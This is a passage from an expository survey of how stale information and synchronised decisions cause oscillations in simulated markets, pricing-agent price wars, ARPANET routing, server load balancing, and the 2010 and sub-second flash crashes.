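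The auction rule does not seem to have been responsible, because Steiglitz and colleagues got similar results with another auction that matched individual buyers with sellers at separate prices. However, they did not vary the age of the price, and all 1,000 agents decided at the same moment each day. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of old prices from that of simultaneous choice.

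On day 1,000, Steiglitz and colleagues added 200 speculators, who neither produced nor ate food. Half of them bought when the previous day's price was well below a running average of past prices and sold when it was well above. The other half bought when the slope of the price curve was increasing and sold when it was decreasing. From then on, the price generally stayed within 5 to 10 per cent of equilibrium, about 800 units or more of food changed hands every day, and total wealth grew faster.

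The speculators helped by storing food when it was cheap and selling it when it was expensive. This affected the market at once, whereas a change in production first had to fill or empty the agents' stores. The speculators used the same day-old prices as everyone else, so fresher information cannot explain the improvement.

Steadier prices left less for speculators to earn. Those who followed the slope profited greatly when they were the only speculators, but lost most of their starting gold once the others joined them. The speculators who used averages kept making money from the small swings that remained, whereas the agents with current reports in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations earned nothing extra while they kept a population's behavior steady.

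Steiglitz and colleagues concede that cobweb theory does not strictly describe their market, because its supply and demand curves shift every day with the agents' stocks. They saw "seemingly chaotic" behaviour for some ranges of skill and left it for later study. They cite laboratory work by Arlington Williams and Vernon Smith in which speculation also reduced price swings among human traders.

In *A Supply Chain as a Network of Auctions*, Moyaux, McBurney and Wooldridge (2007) report that they replicated the experiments with different auction software, but they do not print the results. According to their summary of later work, speculators can also create price bubbles, so they do not always steady prices.

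Another follow-up they describe, by Mizuta and colleagues in 2003, is a better test of market rules. It changed only the figure the auctioneer announced after each round, which agents used as the starting point for their next bids. When the figure was a plain average of all bids and offers, the price slowly reached equilibrium. When the average was weighted by their quantities, the price fluctuated forever, and a different weighting made it converge quickly. The announced figure was one round old in all three cases, so its age cannot account for the difference.

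Moyaux and colleagues' simplest market has one buyer and one seller, who each try to keep 1,500 units in stock. The amounts produced and consumed are fixed, which rules out a cobweb. If the two start with 3,000 units between them, the price fluctuates smoothly. With one unit fewer it moves erratically, and with one unit more it falls to zero. Whichever trader names the larger quantity sets the price, so a single surplus unit lets the seller push the price down in every round. Moyaux and colleagues dismiss the collapse as unrealistic, but it shows how much a detail of the auction can matter when there are very few traders.

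### Programs that undercut one another

Kephart, who had worked on Spawn, went on to study price-setting programs at IBM. In *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (2000), Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald simulated five sellers of the same product, with production costs set to zero. The highest prices buyers would accept were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quarter of the buyers looked at one random seller, a quarter compared two, and half compared all five. The sellers revised their prices at different times, and each chose the price that would bring the highest immediate profit given the others' current prices.

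The sellers undercut one another until the price reached 0.0196. One of them then raised its price to 0.5, the others set theirs just below that, and the undercutting began again.

The number of prices each buyer compares explains the turning point. The cheapest seller gets 65 per cent of the buyers: everyone who compares five prices, two fifths of those who compare two and a fifth of those who look at only one. A seller with a much higher price keeps only the 5 per cent who look at no other seller, but it can charge them the monopoly price of 0.5. Once the low price falls below 0.0196, a seller earns more from that 5 per cent than from the 65 per cent. If every buyer compared all the prices, no seller would gain by jumping back up.

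This cycle continues because each seller chooses its price as if the others' prices would stay where they are. Old information and simultaneous choice do not cause it, since every seller sees current prices and no two have to move together. The price is not overshooting an equilibrium either, because there is no set of fixed prices that all five sellers would want to keep.

Owners have little reason to give up this short-sighted strategy. If all five sellers use it, each earns 0.0337 on average, compared with 0.05 if they all kept to a price of 0.5. If all five use a simpler method, moving the price in one direction until profit falls and then reversing, each earns 0.0387. But if one of them uses the short-sighted strategy instead, it earns 0.0690 and the other four earn only 0.0225 each. Every owner would therefore gain by switching to the short-sighted strategy, but if all switched, each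 would earn less than before.

Civilini and Latora (2025), in *Dynamics of price formation on complex networks*, compared gradual and full price adjustments in a market with two sellers at different points along a line. Buyers know both prices and count the distance to a seller as part of the cost. In one example, prices settled when the sellers could move only one unit at a time, but cycled when they could go straight to the most profitable price. When the sellers were far enough apart, prices settled or fluctuated slightly around fixed values even with full adjustments. Civilini and Latora note that similar cycles have appeared in retail petrol markets and on online bidding platforms.

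Whether prices settle also depends on what buyers want. *Price dynamics and quality in information markets* reports tests of five pricing strategies, some of which needed perfect knowledge and some very little. All five led to stable prices when buyers cared about quality, but most led to large cyclical price wars when buyers cared about price.

Kephart and colleagues then gave sellers foresight through Q-learning, which let them estimate later profits as well as immediate ones. In a market with two sellers, one using Q-learning followed its short-sighted rival down to a price of about 0.196, then cut its price straight to 0.037. The rival's best response was to return to 0.5, so the pair skipped the least profitable part of the price war. The learner's average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and the rival's rose to 0.1076.

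When both sellers learned and gave enough weight to future profits, prices never fell below 0.44. Together the two earned about 97 per cent of what a cartel would have earned. Foresight nearly ended the price wars, but at the buyers' expense. The learners' strategies kept shifting slightly. Kephart and colleagues had to stop at two sellers because each learner stored a value for every combination of prices, and with three sellers there were too many values to learn.

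Faster repricing would not end the price wars either. Among short-sighted sellers, the one that revises its price most often earns the most, so Kephart and colleagues expected an arms race in repricing speed. They imagined a bookseller that checks a million titles a day through a price-comparison service. If each search took 20 seconds, the service would be handling several hundred searches at once for this customer alone. They suggested that such services charge for price information to discourage needless checks. Without a charge, an overloaded service might return increasingly outdated prices, and this delay would add to a price cycle that had begun without it.

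### Why some markets settled

A cobweb cycle was unlikely in Spawn because the number of idle machines did not depend on the price. One might have formed if owners had decided each day whether to offer their machines based on the previous day's price. Programs that spend a fixed income buy about 1 per cent less machine time when the price rises by 1 per cent. If owners responded to the same rise by offering 2 per cent more time the next day, each swing would be about twice the size of the last. Steiglitz and colleagues' agents did adjust supply to the previous day's price, and their market cycled until speculators began to absorb the surpluses.

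A market can also settle because it finds its price much faster than conditions change. In *Power Markets for Controlling Smart Matter*, Guenther, Hogg and Huberman (1997) simulated a chain of 27 weights joined by springs, with a force that pushes any displaced weight further from its place. A device at each weight buys power to push it back, and demands more the further the weight has moved. With limited power, this market held the chain in place, whereas two simpler methods of control failed. The simulation is good evidence that prices can direct scarce power to where it is needed, but it assumes that the market reaches its clearing price much faster than the weights move, so it does not test the effect of late prices.

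More current price information should therefore help most where sellers commit before they know what they will be paid. It would not steady the single Spawn auction, because every bid there is already current. Short-sighted sellers who learned a rival's price sooner would probably just undercut it sooner.

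## Computer networks: routing and load balancing on stale reports

Computer networks are the closest real match to the Huberman-Hogg model. The payoff is a short wait, engineers can measure how old a load report is, and prices usually don't affect the choice. Operators have also observed the oscillations, most famously on the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet.

### The ARPANET's alternating links

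Each ARPANET node decided for itself where to send a packet next. From May 1979, every node timed the packets on its outgoing links, averaged the times over ten seconds and sent the averages to all the other nodes if they had changed enough. Each node used these averages to compute the quickest route to each destination. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains that this worked well in light traffic, when a packet's delay depended mostly on the line itself. In heavy traffic the delay depended on the queue, and a measured delay was a good forecast of later delays only if few nodes changed their routes in response to it.

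Their example has two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. If most of the traffic is on A, packets queue there and the measured delay rises so much that nearly every node switches to B. A then has the shorter measured delay, so the traffic moves back. At any moment one link is overloaded and the other almost idle, so about half the capacity between the regions goes unused. The swings also trigger extra routing updates, which use up bandwidth and processor time.

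A faster network would not have cured this, because most of the delay came from measuring over ten-second periods, while packets typically crossed the network in much less than a second. The nodes also recalculated their routes as soon as an update arrived, so they all did it at almost the same time. Staggering the recalculations might have helped, but a packet carried only its destination, not its route, so nodes working from different figures could have sent it round in circles. To prevent that, Khanna and Zinky would have had to redesign how the network forwarded packets.

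Khanna and Zinky instead changed how strongly routing reacted to load. Under the old system, the reported cost of a heavily loaded 56-kilobit-a-second link could be 20 times that of an idle one. Using the network's real layout and peak traffic from July 1987, they calculated how much traffic an average link would lose at each reported cost. They measured cost in hops, with one hop equal to the cost of an ordinary idle link. At a cost of four hops, which the old system reported for a link only 75 per cent full, the link would lose more than 90 per cent of its traffic.

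The revised metric, in use from July 1987, gave the same link a value of two hops, and less than 30 per cent of the traffic would leave. The value for such a line stayed constant until the line was half full and never exceeded three hops. Each update could change the value by only slightly more than half a hop, so a link that suddenly became busy lost its traffic over several updates, starting with the routes that had the best alternatives.

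According to Khanna and Zinky, the revision changed the equilibrium and the gain, the control engineering term for how strongly a system reacts to an error. The gain corresponds to the response slope s. If anything, the revision lengthened the delay, because the new metric gave equal weight to the latest measurement and the running average of earlier ones. This made the figures about ten seconds older on average.

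The limits on cost also mattered because, under heavy load, the old metric could have an equilibrium that was stable against small disturbances, while a larger disturbance started swings between overload and idleness that did not die out. A test based on small disturbances, like the one behind the critical delay, would have missed this instability. Even adding a line could be a large enough disturbance, so the revised metric started new lines at their highest cost and let traffic move onto them gradually.

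Khanna and Zinky compared peak hours before and after the change.

| | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kilobits a second) | 366 | 414 |
| Round-trip time (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 |
| Shortest possible path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 |

Round-trip time fell by 47 per cent although traffic rose by 13 per cent, and the number of packets lost to congestion dropped sharply. Part of the improvement was luck, because in August people happened to be communicating with nearer nodes, which shortened the shortest possible paths by 18 per cent. Multiplying traffic by path length suggests that the links carried about 15 per cent less in total than in May, and roughly half of that reduction would have happened without the new metric. Khanna and Zinky attribute most of the improvement to steadier routing. That is plausible given the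 size of the improvement, but comparing two months does not show exactly how much steadier routing contributed.

Under the new metric, all the packets between two nodes took the same route at any given time, and adjusting the gain could not fix the problem this caused. If a few large flows made up most of the traffic, moving one of them could overload the link it moved to, even if routing reacted only mildly to changes in load. Only splitting a flow over several paths would help.

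### Worse than choosing at random

Load balancing across servers allows a more precise test, because a simulation can vary only the age of the reports. Mitzenmacher simulated 100 servers, with tasks arriving at random at 90 per cent of the servers' combined capacity. One unit of time is the average time a server takes to complete a task. Tasks that choose a server at random spend an average of 10 units waiting and being served.

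If the reports are current, sending each task to the shortest queue is much better than choosing a server at random. But if the reports are even slightly out of date, it becomes worse, especially when the servers are busy. Suppose five of 100 servers have empty queues when a report appears. About 90 tasks arrive in the next unit of time and all go to those five servers, so each receives about 18 tasks and finishes one. A task that arrives at the end of that unit waits behind about 17 others, while some of the other 95 servers run out of work.

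Mitzenmacher found this herding under several models of old information. In one, all the servers posted their queue lengths together at regular intervals. In another, every task saw the queues as they had been a fixed time earlier. In a third, each server posted its own queue length at random times. Herding also occurred in TranSend, a real service that ran on a cluster of machines. Its designers at first saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" because they updated the load information periodically.

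In Mitzenmacher's simulations, the remedy is for each task to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter reported queue. When the reports had a fixed age of 1 time unit, tasks spent 3.2 units in the system. They spent 4.9 units when the age was 5 and 6.7 when it was 10, compared with 10 units when each task joined a server at random.

Choosing between two random servers is robust because it limits how many tasks any one server can receive. Each server appears in only 2 per cent of the pairs, so it receives at most 2 per cent of the tasks, even if its reported queue is always the shorter one. That is 1.8 tasks per unit of time, and since the server finishes one task in that time, its queue grows by at most 0.8. With three choices, it could receive 2.7 tasks and its queue would grow more than twice as fast, which helps explain why two choices beat three over a wide range of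 report ages.

The two-choice rule loses its advantage when reports are very fresh or very old. Dahlin points out that in one of Mitzenmacher's cases with periodic updates, joining the shortest of all 100 queues beat two choices by more than 70 per cent when the updates came less than 0.1 units apart. Two choices beat random choice up to an interval of about 36 units, but at 100 units random choice was twice as good. The rule also needs enough servers. It still worked with eight, but with only two it amounts to joining the shorter queue, so jobs again rush to the same server.

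Mitzenmacher also varied the ages of the reports. When each task saw a report of random age, drawn from an exponential distribution with the same mean as before, every strategy did far better, even joining the shortest queue. This was partly because 63 per cent of the reports were then younger than average. When the ages were instead spread evenly between half the mean and one and a half times the mean, no task had very fresh information, but performance was still noticeably better than with a fixed age. Tasks that arrived together saw different queues and went to different servers, much as the mixed delays in Youssefmir and Huberman's model kept agents from reacting together.

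### Trusting a report less as it ages

Sending each task to the less loaded of two randomly chosen servers ignores most of the available load information, whether it is fresh or old. Dahlin proposed using all of it and adjusting for its age. A client takes the last reported load of each server, estimates how many tasks will arrive before the next report, and works out what share of them each server should get so that the loads are equal by then. It then picks a server at random for each task, using those shares as the probabilities.

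Suppose that two equally fast servers report queues of 10 and 4 tasks. If 6 tasks will arrive before the next report, they should all go to the second server. If 20 will arrive, the second server should get 13 of them, or 65 per cent. If 200 will arrive, it should get 103, which is barely more than half. The same difference of 6 tasks thus produces a weaker and weaker response as the interval grows. (Tasks that finish in the meantime don't change the answer as long as both servers stay busy.)

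In Dahlin's simulations, this method matched the most aggressive rules when the reports were fresh and outperformed the existing alternatives by up to 60 per cent when they were moderately old. It did not collapse even when the reports were extremely old. Its main drawback is that, unlike the method of two random choices, it requires the client to know the age of the report and the rate at which tasks arrive, and it can perform poorly if either estimate is wrong.

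A central dispatcher can do better still by immediately adding each task it sends to the posted queue length. Mitzenmacher reports that TranSend stopped its oscillations with essentially this method. In simulations with many servers and long update intervals, the method performed substantially better than two random choices. The dispatcher's count is still late in removing finished tasks, but it includes the newly sent tasks that cause the rush. Independent senders have no record of one another's tasks, so they cannot keep such a count unless they share the list.

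### How slowly traffic must move

Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, asked which rerouting rules are guaranteed to converge in a network of any shape. Their agents each control a negligible amount of traffic, reconsider their paths at random moments and consult a bulletin board of path latencies that is updated at regular intervals. If agents always switch to the better path, the traffic oscillates no matter how often the board is updated. The traffic converges to an equilibrium, in which no agent could find a faster path, if agents switch only with a probability that depends on how much time they would save and the updates are not too far apart.

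According to Fischer and Vöcking, oscillation is harder to avoid when latency rises more steeply with load and when the information can be older. In Fischer's *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (2007), the rate at which agents move must be inversely proportional to both the maximum steepness and the length of the update period. If updates come half as often, for example, agents must be half as ready to switch. The traffic then converges for any finite update period. Dahlin's shares also shrink in inverse proportion to the information's age, as does the slope that the Huberman-Hogg formula allows when the response is steep.

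The statement that always switching causes oscillation at any delay sounds more alarming than it is. Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2020), in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*, solve the case of two equal paths exactly. If agents reconsider at rate r and their information is a time T old, the share of traffic on a path peaks at

A = 1 − 1/(2e^(rT)),

and a full cycle lasts 2·ln(2e^(rT) − 1)/r. This is the Huberman-Hogg equation for agents that make no errors. If the information is one review interval old, the share swings between about 18 and 82 per cent. At a tenth of an interval it swings between 45 and 55 per cent, and at a hundredth between 49.5 and 50.5, which few operators would notice.

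Scherrer and colleagues also simulated a rule of Fischer and Vöcking's type, in which an agent on the slower path switches with probability μ times the reported latency difference. Each path's latency equals its share of the traffic, and the reports are two review intervals old. With μ = 0.1 the shares approach equality without overshooting. With μ = 0.5 they overshoot and then settle, and with μ = 1 they oscillate forever.

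In a tangent-line calculation made here for the same case, the boundary is at μrT = π/2, or μ ≈ 0.79. The highest μ that avoids overshooting is about 0.18. At that value, if the reported split is 60 to 40, only 3.6 per cent of the agents that reconsider on the busier path should switch. Small gaps then shrink over a time of about one delay, which is the fastest this rule can correct them without overshooting.

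Under this rule, an agent that sees no difference stays where it is, which avoids the pointless moves that agents in the Huberman-Hogg model make even at equilibrium. But those moves have a steadying effect. Without them, as in Itkin's punishment model, a long enough delay always causes oscillation unless μ is reduced.

Most of these results are theorems about idealized traffic. Fischer also built a routing protocol based on them and tested it in a simulator that modelled individual packets, the internet's usual congestion control and realistic web browsing. The protocol gradually adjusted how each router split its traffic among the next routers. It converged quickly and significantly increased how much data a single operator's network could carry.

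### Senders with their own interests

The ARPANET's engineers could replace the software on every node, and Fischer's routers also belong to one operator. But a sender that minimizes only its own waiting time might ignore a rule that keeps everyone else's traffic steady. Mitzenmacher tested this by letting some tasks join the shortest reported queue while the rest chose between two random servers. The table shows the average time each group spent in the system.

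| Age of reports | Greedy tasks, when 1% are greedy | Other tasks | Greedy tasks, when 25% are greedy | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 3.22 | 3.03 | 3.26 |
| 5 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 6.89 | 6.81 | 10.94 | 8.24 |

When reports are 1 unit old, greedy tasks do better than the others, with little harm to them. At an age of 5, greedy tasks do better only while they make up less than about 5 per cent of the total. The two groups do equally well at that share, so if tasks could choose whether to be greedy, the number of greedy ones would probably stop growing near that point. The average time would then be 5.06 units, only 2 per cent more than with no greedy tasks. At an age of 10, greedy tasks do slightly worse than the others even when they make up only 1 per cent of the total, and at 25 per cent they do worse than they would by choosing at random.

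A sender may care about predictability as well as average time, however. With reports 10 units old and 5 per cent of tasks greedy, the greedy tasks took longer on average (7.5 units against 7.0), but their times varied less. A program with a deadline might prefer that, and so add to the rush.

Scherrer and colleagues study proposed internet designs in which the sender of a packet chooses its route across several companies' networks, so no single operator can prescribe how senders behave. They find that each sender has a reason to abandon the cautious rule. If all senders follow it with μ = 0.1, the busier path stays busier until the two are nearly equal. An old report therefore still identifies the better path, and a sender that switches at once benefits sooner than the rest. They show that a sender can also gain by deviating when μ = 0.5. If all senders abandon the rule, the traffic oscillates.

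The two results differ because a greedy choice helps only while an old report still ranks the options correctly. Among 100 busy servers, the queue that was shortest 10 time units ago is probably no longer the shortest, particularly when other greedy tasks have used the same report. When two paths approach equality slowly, the ranking stays correct for a long time. A rule that makes a network steadier therefore also makes its old reports more reliable, which increases the incentive to exploit them.

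Neither study covers everything self-interested agents might do. Mitzenmacher allowed only one kind of deviation, and Scherrer and colleagues assume that each sender is too small to affect the load and reacts only to the latest report. A company that sent a tenth of all the traffic would change the load it faced by moving its traffic, and a program that remembered earlier reports could learn the timing of the swings and act before they happened.

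Scherrer and colleagues propose two ways to give senders an incentive to behave steadily. Under the first, FLOSS, senders register for one path for a fixed period, and the operator drops packets from those who use a path without registering. The period is longer than the delay, so the loads stay constant until everyone has an accurate report. The operator then allows a few senders to leave the busier path, but never so many that the other path becomes the busier one. If the split is 60 to 40, at most 10 of the 60 may move. Scherrer and colleagues prove that following these rules is in each sender's own interest, because senders on the emptier path have no reason to leave it and those on the busier path can do no better than to move when they have permission.

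FLOSS removes the rush without needing fresher reports or more varied senders, but if a path fails, its senders are stuck on it until the operator notices. The second mechanism, CROSS, lets senders register for a spare path in case theirs fails. It also makes switching paths costly, so senders have little reason to switch just to get a lower load.

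## Financial markets: what flash crashes do and do not show

On financial exchanges, programs already trade with each other faster than any person can follow, and prices occasionally collapse and recover within minutes or even milliseconds. In the best-documented of these flash crashes, prices fell mainly because buyers withdrew. That mechanism differs from the one in the delay model, even though flash crashes look like traders overshooting on old information, rushing out of the market and then back in.

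### The crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it jointly and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. It used a program that sold at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

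The table also includes counts of the buy orders waiting in the market, taken from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser about the investigation.

| Time | E-mini market | Contracts in waiting buy orders |
|---|---|---|
| Start of day | Trading opens | about 100,000 |
| 2:32 | The fund starts selling | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 | The price begins to fall about 5 per cent in five minutes | 15,000 |
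| 2:45:28 | The exchange's safeguard pauses trading for five seconds | under 1,050 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies | |
| 2:51 | The fund finishes selling | |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its earlier level | |

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much, bought some of the fund's contracts and soon sold them again, often to each other. CFTC and SEC staff found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought a net total of only about 200. This "hot potato" trading raised the volume without adding buyers who would hold the contracts, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. The program finished the order in about nineteen minutes, whereas it would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes at the average volume of the previous three days.

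The link between volume and selling was a positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same. It was probably too weak to keep growing by itself, because the program's own sales would have kept raising its selling rate only if each contract it sold had changed hands more than eleven times within a minute.

Heavy selling alone cannot explain the fall either. After the pause, buyers came back and the price rose, even though the fund sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts more than twice as fast as before. The timing suggests that the pause helped, since traders could enter and cancel orders during those five seconds but no trades took place.

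By then the fall had spread to shares, because arbitrageurs had been buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes. Some securities traded for a penny or less, because the only buy orders left were "stub quotes", which dealers place far from the market price and do not expect to trade on.

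### Why buyers disappeared

Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much. It depends on traders who will buy from a seller now and wait for another buyer. They risk a loss while they wait, so they limit how much they hold. When the price falls, their holdings lose value, they reach their limits, and they stop buying. Fewer buy orders remain, so the next sale lowers the price further and causes other traders to reach their limits. If the remaining buy orders are spread evenly over prices, a sale lowers the price a hundred times as far when only 1 per cent of the usual orders remain.

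In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found clear signs of such limits in records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. The 16 most active short-term traders, which they classed as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and nearly 200 slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could absorb less than a tenth of the fund's order.

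The statistical relationship between the high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was the same during the fall as on the three previous days, so the records show no sign that these traders panicked. The same relationship for the market makers did change. But the same behaviour can do more harm in a thin market. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped significantly further. A sale of that size would hardly have moved the price that morning, when buyers were offering to take 100,000 contracts.

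An early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010) concluded that fast traders appeared to have made the fall worse by competing with other sellers for the few remaining buyers. The later version makes the narrower claim that the fast traders' trading pattern stayed the same, and warns against inferring cause and effect from the figures, because prices and holdings influence each other. Berman reports that 17 high-frequency firms in the share market did shift towards selling as prices fell, roughly in line with everyone else, and traded much less after 2:45.

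SEC staff also asked trading firms why they had stopped buying shares. Many said that prices were moving too fast, that they had reached limits on risk or losses, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or the result of a data fault. Trading on faulty data would have been unsafe, and the firms did not necessarily want to trade even if the prices were real. These are the firms' own explanations, but they would account for why nobody bought Procter & Gamble at a 23 per cent discount.

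The firms had different rules for when to stop trading, so some withdrew while others continued. Berman compares the result to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. Variety among agents stabilized Hogg and Huberman's simulated populations, but variety in the firms' stopping rules seems to have added to the confusion that afternoon.

The usual warning signs were also absent. The number of orders close to the current E-mini price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell rapidly. The decline was in orders further from the current price, which are filled only after the nearer ones are gone.

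### Late quotes and scattered exchanges

Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, summarize a rival account from Nanex, a market data company. Nanex argued that delays in the public price feed and a flood of quotes, combined with bad news from Greece and sales of E-minis, had set off a feedback loop. It also argued that the fund's program had placed sell orders and waited for buyers to accept them, and could not have pushed the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later found that only half of the fund's sell orders were of this kind, as Kirilenko and colleagues note.

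The order of events counts against late quotes as the original cause. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, and buyers disappeared there before they did in the share market. Most firms that supplied liquidity in shares received prices directly from the exchanges, not through the public feed. Late quotes could still have added to the disorder in shares. The SEC analysed most of its data minute by minute, and Berman acknowledges that this may have missed shorter events.

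Shares trade on many exchanges at once, and this fragmentation may have deepened their fall. Ananth Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds that sank to stub quotes had relatively fragmented trading. Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the link between the E-mini and the main fund tracking the same index may have broken, which would have stopped arbitrageurs from bringing in buyers from the other market.

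Manipulation may also have contributed to the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash without intending to trade on them, a practice called spoofing. They said these orders had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The explanations are compatible, since a large order, false orders and doubtful data can all drive buyers away.

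### Crashes that last less than a second

The 2010 crash was slow enough for people to watch. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012; revised version published 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much faster events. They counted a crash or spike whenever a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, about twelve per trading day across the market.

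Events lasting more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes events rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds were included. Johnson and colleagues note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice a checkmate. They infer that only machines trade at these speeds, and that the machines must use simple strategies to be fast enough.

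The model resembles the minority game, with N agents that look at the last m price movements. The market contains 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. When there are fewer strategies than agents, many agents share a strategy and trade in the same direction, so typical price changes grow in proportion to N. When there are more strategies than agents, price changes grow only as the square root of N. With 1,000 agents, the formulas give a typical change of between 144 and 204 units for 16 strategies, but only about 30 units for 8,192.

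As in the minority game, the rushes come from similar strategies rather than late information. But Johnson and colleagues had no data on who was trading or with what strategies. They inferred the crowding from the speed and size of the events and accept that other explanations may fit.

Golub and colleagues offer an explanation based on market rules. US rules protect the best price displayed on each exchange, but not the orders waiting behind it. A trader in a hurry can use an "intermarket sweep order", which takes the best prices on every exchange while also working down through the remaining orders on one of them. The price there collapses even if better offers are waiting behind the best prices elsewhere.

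They examined 5,140 of the events, from four volatile months. In 67.85 per cent, sweep orders made up the whole crash or spike, apart from any initial trades at normal prices. Automatic routing of orders between exchanges accounted for 4.64 per cent, and 27.51 per cent fitted neither description. In one example from October 2008, Goldman Sachs's share price fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, and the last 57 carried the sweep marker.

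A single large order meeting dozens of small ones could produce a run of trades like that, without a crowd of machines. Johnson and colleagues had argued that crashes and spikes were equally common, so a faulty rule about falling prices was unlikely to explain them. Sweep orders can push prices either way, so this objection doesn't apply to them. But the sweep marker records how a trader carried out an order, not the reason for it. If twenty programs with the same strategy all sent sweep orders, the record would look much the same.

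The dates of the events also fit poorly with a shortage of strategies as the main cause. Of the 18,520 events recorded over 72 months, 2,919, or nearly 16 per cent, happened in October 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. Trading programs may have become more alike that month, but violent price movements and scarce buyers are a simpler explanation, and would also explain why the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions.

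### How well the delay model fits

In the delay model, and in the cobweb markets described earlier, a full swing takes between two and four times the delay. The E-mini took 36 minutes to fall and recover, so traders would have needed information 9 to 18 minutes old to produce that swing. The steepest fall and the rebound took about 15 minutes, which would still require a delay of nearly 4 minutes. The fund's program used data from only the previous minute, and the fast traders had much newer prices. The price also did not keep swinging, although a strongly damped oscillation might show only one large swing.

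In the model, the number of agents also stays the same, and those leaving one resource move to another. On 6 May, many traders left the market altogether. Some stopped trading because they doubted their data, which may have been old, whereas the model's agents trust old reports and act on them.

The duration of the shortest events is consistent with delay as a cause. The crashes and spikes that Golub and colleagues studied lasted 413 milliseconds on average, and information a few tenths of a second old could produce swings of that length. Neither study tested whether the swings lengthened when the price feed slowed down.

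Forced selling can also cause a sharp fall without any overshoot. Many small investors leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. On 6 May these orders added sales just as buyers were withdrawing. Borrowed money has a similar effect, because lenders sell a borrower's holdings when their value falls too far. In October 2025, after a US tariff announcement, cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions backed by borrowed money within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

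Some crashes begin with a simple mistake. In May 2022, Stockholm's main share index fell by as much as 8 per cent in five minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe* reported that traders suspected an error. UK regulators later fined Citigroup because one of its traders, who had meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's systems sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Better order controls would have prevented this crash, but fresher prices or more varied strategies would not have.

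Delay has a clearer effect on ordinary days, when it moves money from slow traders to fast ones. If a market maker is slow to update a price after news arrives, a faster program can profit by trading at the old price. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders made about 34 per cent of all purchases from waiting sell orders, but 58 per cent of those for the last 100 contracts before a price rise. This fits the theory that high-frequency traders profit from outdated prices, though the records do not show what information they had.

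### Ordinary days

Heavy machine trading can coexist with stable prices. On those same three days, the 16 high-frequency accounts took part in about a third of all trading, and volatility was not abnormal. After the accounts bought more than they sold in a given second, the price typically rose by 17 per cent of the smallest possible price step, or about $2 on a contract worth more than $50,000.

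A better test compares shares that received new technology at different times. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic quoting in stages, which made algorithmic trading easier for some shares before others. Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Menkveld used this as a natural experiment and reported in 2011 that more algorithmic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. The result concerns ordinary trading costs and does not show what happens in a crisis.

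Sub-second crashes take up very little of the trading day. If all 18,520 lasted as long as the average in Golub and colleagues' sample, they would add up to about two hours over six years, across every US share. But their effects last longer. After the crashes, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider and traders offered to buy and sell fewer shares.

A market can be cheap to trade in and calm on most days and still lose its buyers suddenly. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) shows how this could happen in a mathematical model. Market makers keep prices steady by absorbing the trades of programs that follow the latest price movement. Once the money following the trend exceeds a threshold, all the market makers leave together, and they return only when it has fallen well below that threshold.

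### What the records cannot show

There have been too few large flash crashes for reliable statistics, and nobody can rerun 6 May without the fund's order or without the pause. The three previous days are a weak control group because news and trading volume were different too. Traders' strategies are private, so even with account-level records, Kirilenko and colleagues had to sort traders by what they bought and sold. They also could not see orders that never led to a trade.

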